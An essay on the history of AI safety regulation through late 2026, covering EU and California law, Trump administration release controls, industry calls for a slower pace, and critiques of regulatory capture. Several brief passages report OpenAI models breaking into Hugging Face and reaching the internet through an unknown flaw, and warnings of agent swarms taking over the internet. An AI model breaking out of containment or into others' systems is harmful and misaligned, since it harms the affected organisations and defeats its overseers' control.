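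At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Like the open letter of January 2015, the statement named no law. But the 2015 signers had endorsed research, while these executives publicly accepted that their own industry might cause human extinction.

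President Biden issued an executive order that October requiring developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. These requirements were close to Altman's 2015 idea of periodic demonstrations. Because they rested on an executive order, Trump was able to revoke them on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Laws in Brussels and Sacramento

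The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It must then test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a license. Because the threshold is based on computation, regulators don't have to define intelligence to apply it. The difficulty of defining intelligence had been the Stanford panel's main legal objection in 2016.

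California tried to go further in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill for models that cost over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan, outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely, and would have let the state sue a company whose model caused a disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

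In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and give it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not require audits or a shutdown mechanism, or let officials block a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei admits that safety advocates, including Anthropic, concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed possible.

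Opponents then tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years. Seventeen Republican governors objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to override them. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed, but Congress had not enacted it by July. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so California's rules remained in force.

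### The government starts to control releases

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Trump responded on June 2 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking skills. Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

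Trump could not have imposed licensing on his own authority. Just Security points out that he would have needed an existing law that allowed it or a new one from Congress. The order does not cite an existing law that would allow licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored access on July 1. Lawfare considers export control law a plausible basis for the order, and the most likely one.

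OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners on June 26. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, concludes that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single step created one.

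The free-market R Street Institute made an argument similar to that of the progressive Center for American Progress, calling the June 12 directive the very regime that Trump's order had ruled out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as the worst kind of licensing, "arbitrary" and imposed after the fact.

The comparison with licensing is partly fair, because officials can hold back a product. But a nuclear plant's operator can read the standards it has to meet. In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for AI models and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent.

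The secrecy also makes it hard to judge the government's motives. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply chain risk. The June directive may have been a response to a real danger, a punishment or both. Companies can plan around a published rule, even one they dislike. Some people in the industry now wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

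### Calls for a slower pace

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" came out. By the next day, more than 1,200 AI company employees had signed it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. No company wants to slow down alone and lose ground to a less careful rival, and outsiders would need a way to check that everyone had slowed down. Musk had described this problem to the governors in 2017.

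Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signers. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives an early count of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind. That was nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, but about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. The letter is therefore evidence that some employees, including very senior ones, were seriously concerned, but it is little evidence of what most employees thought.

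In September an Anthropic researcher announced his resignation and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Days later, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies took more time over safeguards. He proposed outside evaluators inside companies, joint control of the pace of AI development by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Altman and Musk were among the supporters, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

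Trump rejected an AI slowdown days after CEOs called for one, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). But he accepted a need for some regulation, according to Veiga.

On September 29, Trump and senior executives of six companies, including Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, so the accord covers more than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks the companies promised: internal controls, an internal team to verify them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board.

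The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as evidence that companies had accepted responsibility.

Amodei asked for laws on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants instead:

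- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the models, and the government could block a release, or training itself, through a defined legal process.
- Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a much more capable model might have to wait before it could help build its successor.
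- The law would also moderate the pace of the industry as a whole.

Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, though no outsider could have forced it to. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could endanger the public.

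Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed much stricter rules in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) criticizes the bill for covering AI that people already use. The bill again raises the problem of definition, since a ban on precursors may cover ordinary products.

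### The case against the companies' proposals

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and embedded evaluators more easily than startups can.

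Some people who want regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for a slowdown, and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf therefore objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but not to restraining it.

The regulatory capture argument is stronger against some of Amodei's proposals than others. A limit on the whole industry's pace could preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. A waiting period for the most capable models would restrict the leader first and give rivals time to catch up. Independent testing would help the leaders only if it cost too much for others to compete. If a company stands to gain from a rule, that is a good reason to let someone else write it, but the rule may still be necessary.

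The administration's main objection concerned China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump saw AI leadership as a central part of the rivalry between the two countries. Amodei's answer is to slow American companies while blocking China's access to chips, data centers and stolen models. That could protect the American lead for a while, but only if the controls worked. A verified agreement with China is the alternative, but it would require more cooperation than Trump wanted. He supported an incident hotline between the two governments but rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

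### Altman and Musk in charge of AI companies

Altman, who had no AI product to sell in 2015, continued to speak in favor of regulation as head of OpenAI, while the company opposed particular rules. In June 2023, a month after his Senate testimony, Time magazine published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials the year before to soften the AI Act. The company had argued that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, saying that such rules should come from the federal government.

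Altman's position also changed. In 2015 he thought a little regulation would not erase America's lead, and in 2023 he recommended licenses. In May 2025, according to the Washington Post, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for that lead. By 2026 he was proposing international certification and supporting a slowdown.

Part of this may be a reasonable response to events. Chinese companies were much closer to the leaders in 2025 than in 2015, so Altman's old answer about the American head start no longer settled the question. He could also prefer a federal law to a state one without contradicting himself. But OpenAI's record fits equally well with the explanation that the company liked regulation more when it was distant. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded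 internal safety concerns months before the company's models first broke into other organizations' computers. In the same period, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence.

Musk was more consistent in what he said. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, told senators that September that AI needed a "referee", and backed SB 1047 in 2024. His support for the bill is the best evidence that he meant it, because it would also have applied to his own company, xAI. However, he had set up xAI in the same month he signed the letter, so he was starting to compete with other AI developers while asking them to pause.

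His company's conduct is harder to reconcile with his warnings. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model but did not publish a safety report until the following month. It signed the safety chapter of Europe's voluntary code for AI developers but refused the rest. In December it sued California over a law that makes developers describe their training data. According to thezvi, its employees were conspicuously missing from the July 2026 letter. xAI has behaved much as one would expect from Musk's 2017 argument about competition.

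### Altman's 2015 plan and today's rules

The table compares Altman's proposals with the rules in the EU and the United States. "Partly met" means that a government has adopted part of a proposal, or that only some governments have adopted it.

| Altman's proposal | In force in late 2026 | Proposed or voluntary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agency | An AI Office in the EU; in the United States, existing agencies | A US Department of Artificial Intelligence | Partly met |
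| Look for groups training superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) | EU developers report very large models; no worldwide search | None | Partly met |
| Periodic demonstrations to regulators | Test results for EU regulators and risk summaries for California | Early access for the US government; mandatory tests in Amodei's plan | Partly met |
| A checkpoint at which duties begin | Computing thresholds in the EU and California | Classified tests of hacking ability | Met |
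| Isolated computers for dangerous work | No such requirement | None | Absent |
| Human approval of each self-improvement step | No such requirement | Amodei's speed limit | Absent |
| Outside review of code | No general requirement | Outside auditors under the accord; embedded evaluators | Absent |
| Built-in rules for the first SMI | None | None | Absent |
| Research money for groups that comply | Some public money for safety research, not tied to compliance | None | Partly met |
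| A long-term plan for living with SMI | None | None | Absent |

Governments have mostly adopted the parts that give them information, and have done much less to control how companies develop the most capable systems. The checkpoint counts as met only because legislators chose a number, which measures computing rather than danger.

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Nolan. Air-gapped computers, which have no network connection, would have been much harder to escape. They would also have made some tests less realistic and more expensive, which helps explain why companies don't use them for everything.

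Altman wrote in 2015 that people "should be able to come together and figure out a regulatory strategy quickly", because their political differences were tiny compared with the difference between humans and superhuman machine intelligence. Polls suggest that he was right about the public, but politicians did not agree on a strategy quickly.

### Why majority support did not become law

The first obstacle was that AI was a low political priority. Large majorities favored safety tests, but only 1% of voters in one post-election poll said AI drove their vote in 2026. So a member of Congress who ignored the issue risked little. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that experts feared in September that the chance to pass rules was closing before the midterm elections. After Democrats won control of both houses, Senate Democrats promised to make AI a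 top priority, so this obstacle may be shrinking.

Industry lobbying made the most difference to the details of regulation. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Both houses of the legislature passed it comfortably, but the governor vetoed it, and the law he signed a year later did not require audits. The companies may not have caused the veto, since some academics and Democratic members of Congress also opposed the bill. In Europe, France, Germany and Italy tried in late 2023 to replace binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral. The rules survived in a lighter form. Industry money also went into American elections. Brockman, who signed the White House accord for OpenAI, helped fund the $100 million political network Leading the Future.

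Opponents of regulation could cite rivalry with China without sounding self-interested. Trump did so when he rejected the September slowdown, and Altman had done so earlier when he argued against requiring approval before release. A rule that binds only American companies could help Chinese ones, but mainly if it causes long delays. Companies can report a break-in or publish test results without losing much time, and Congress has not required them to do either.

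Disagreement then led to inaction because the American government divides power between branches. As Just Security explains, the president needs authority from Congress to create a licensing system. Congress needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to pass a law. Republicans controlled both branches until the 2026 elections and mostly followed Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation. States can act on their own within limits set by federal law, but the administration was challenging them in court. The division of power also protected state rules in 2025, when the Senate removed a ten-year block on them that the House had approved.

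California offers a rough test of these explanations. Its companies face the same Chinese competition as the rest of the industry, and many of the most powerful lobbyists work for firms based there. But one party controls both the legislature and the governorship, and the state has an AI safety law while the country does not. This suggests that divided government matters a lot, although California's voters are also more Democratic than voters nationally.

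Amodei also blames the slowness of legislation. He argues that AI can change from a toy into something far more powerful in the years Congress takes to act, and that legislators early on judged AI by what it could do at the time. Many people had judged Altman's warnings the same way in 2015.

Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton reports that Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Newsweek some Republicans may now cooperate on AI safety, but that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expected the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passed. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted.
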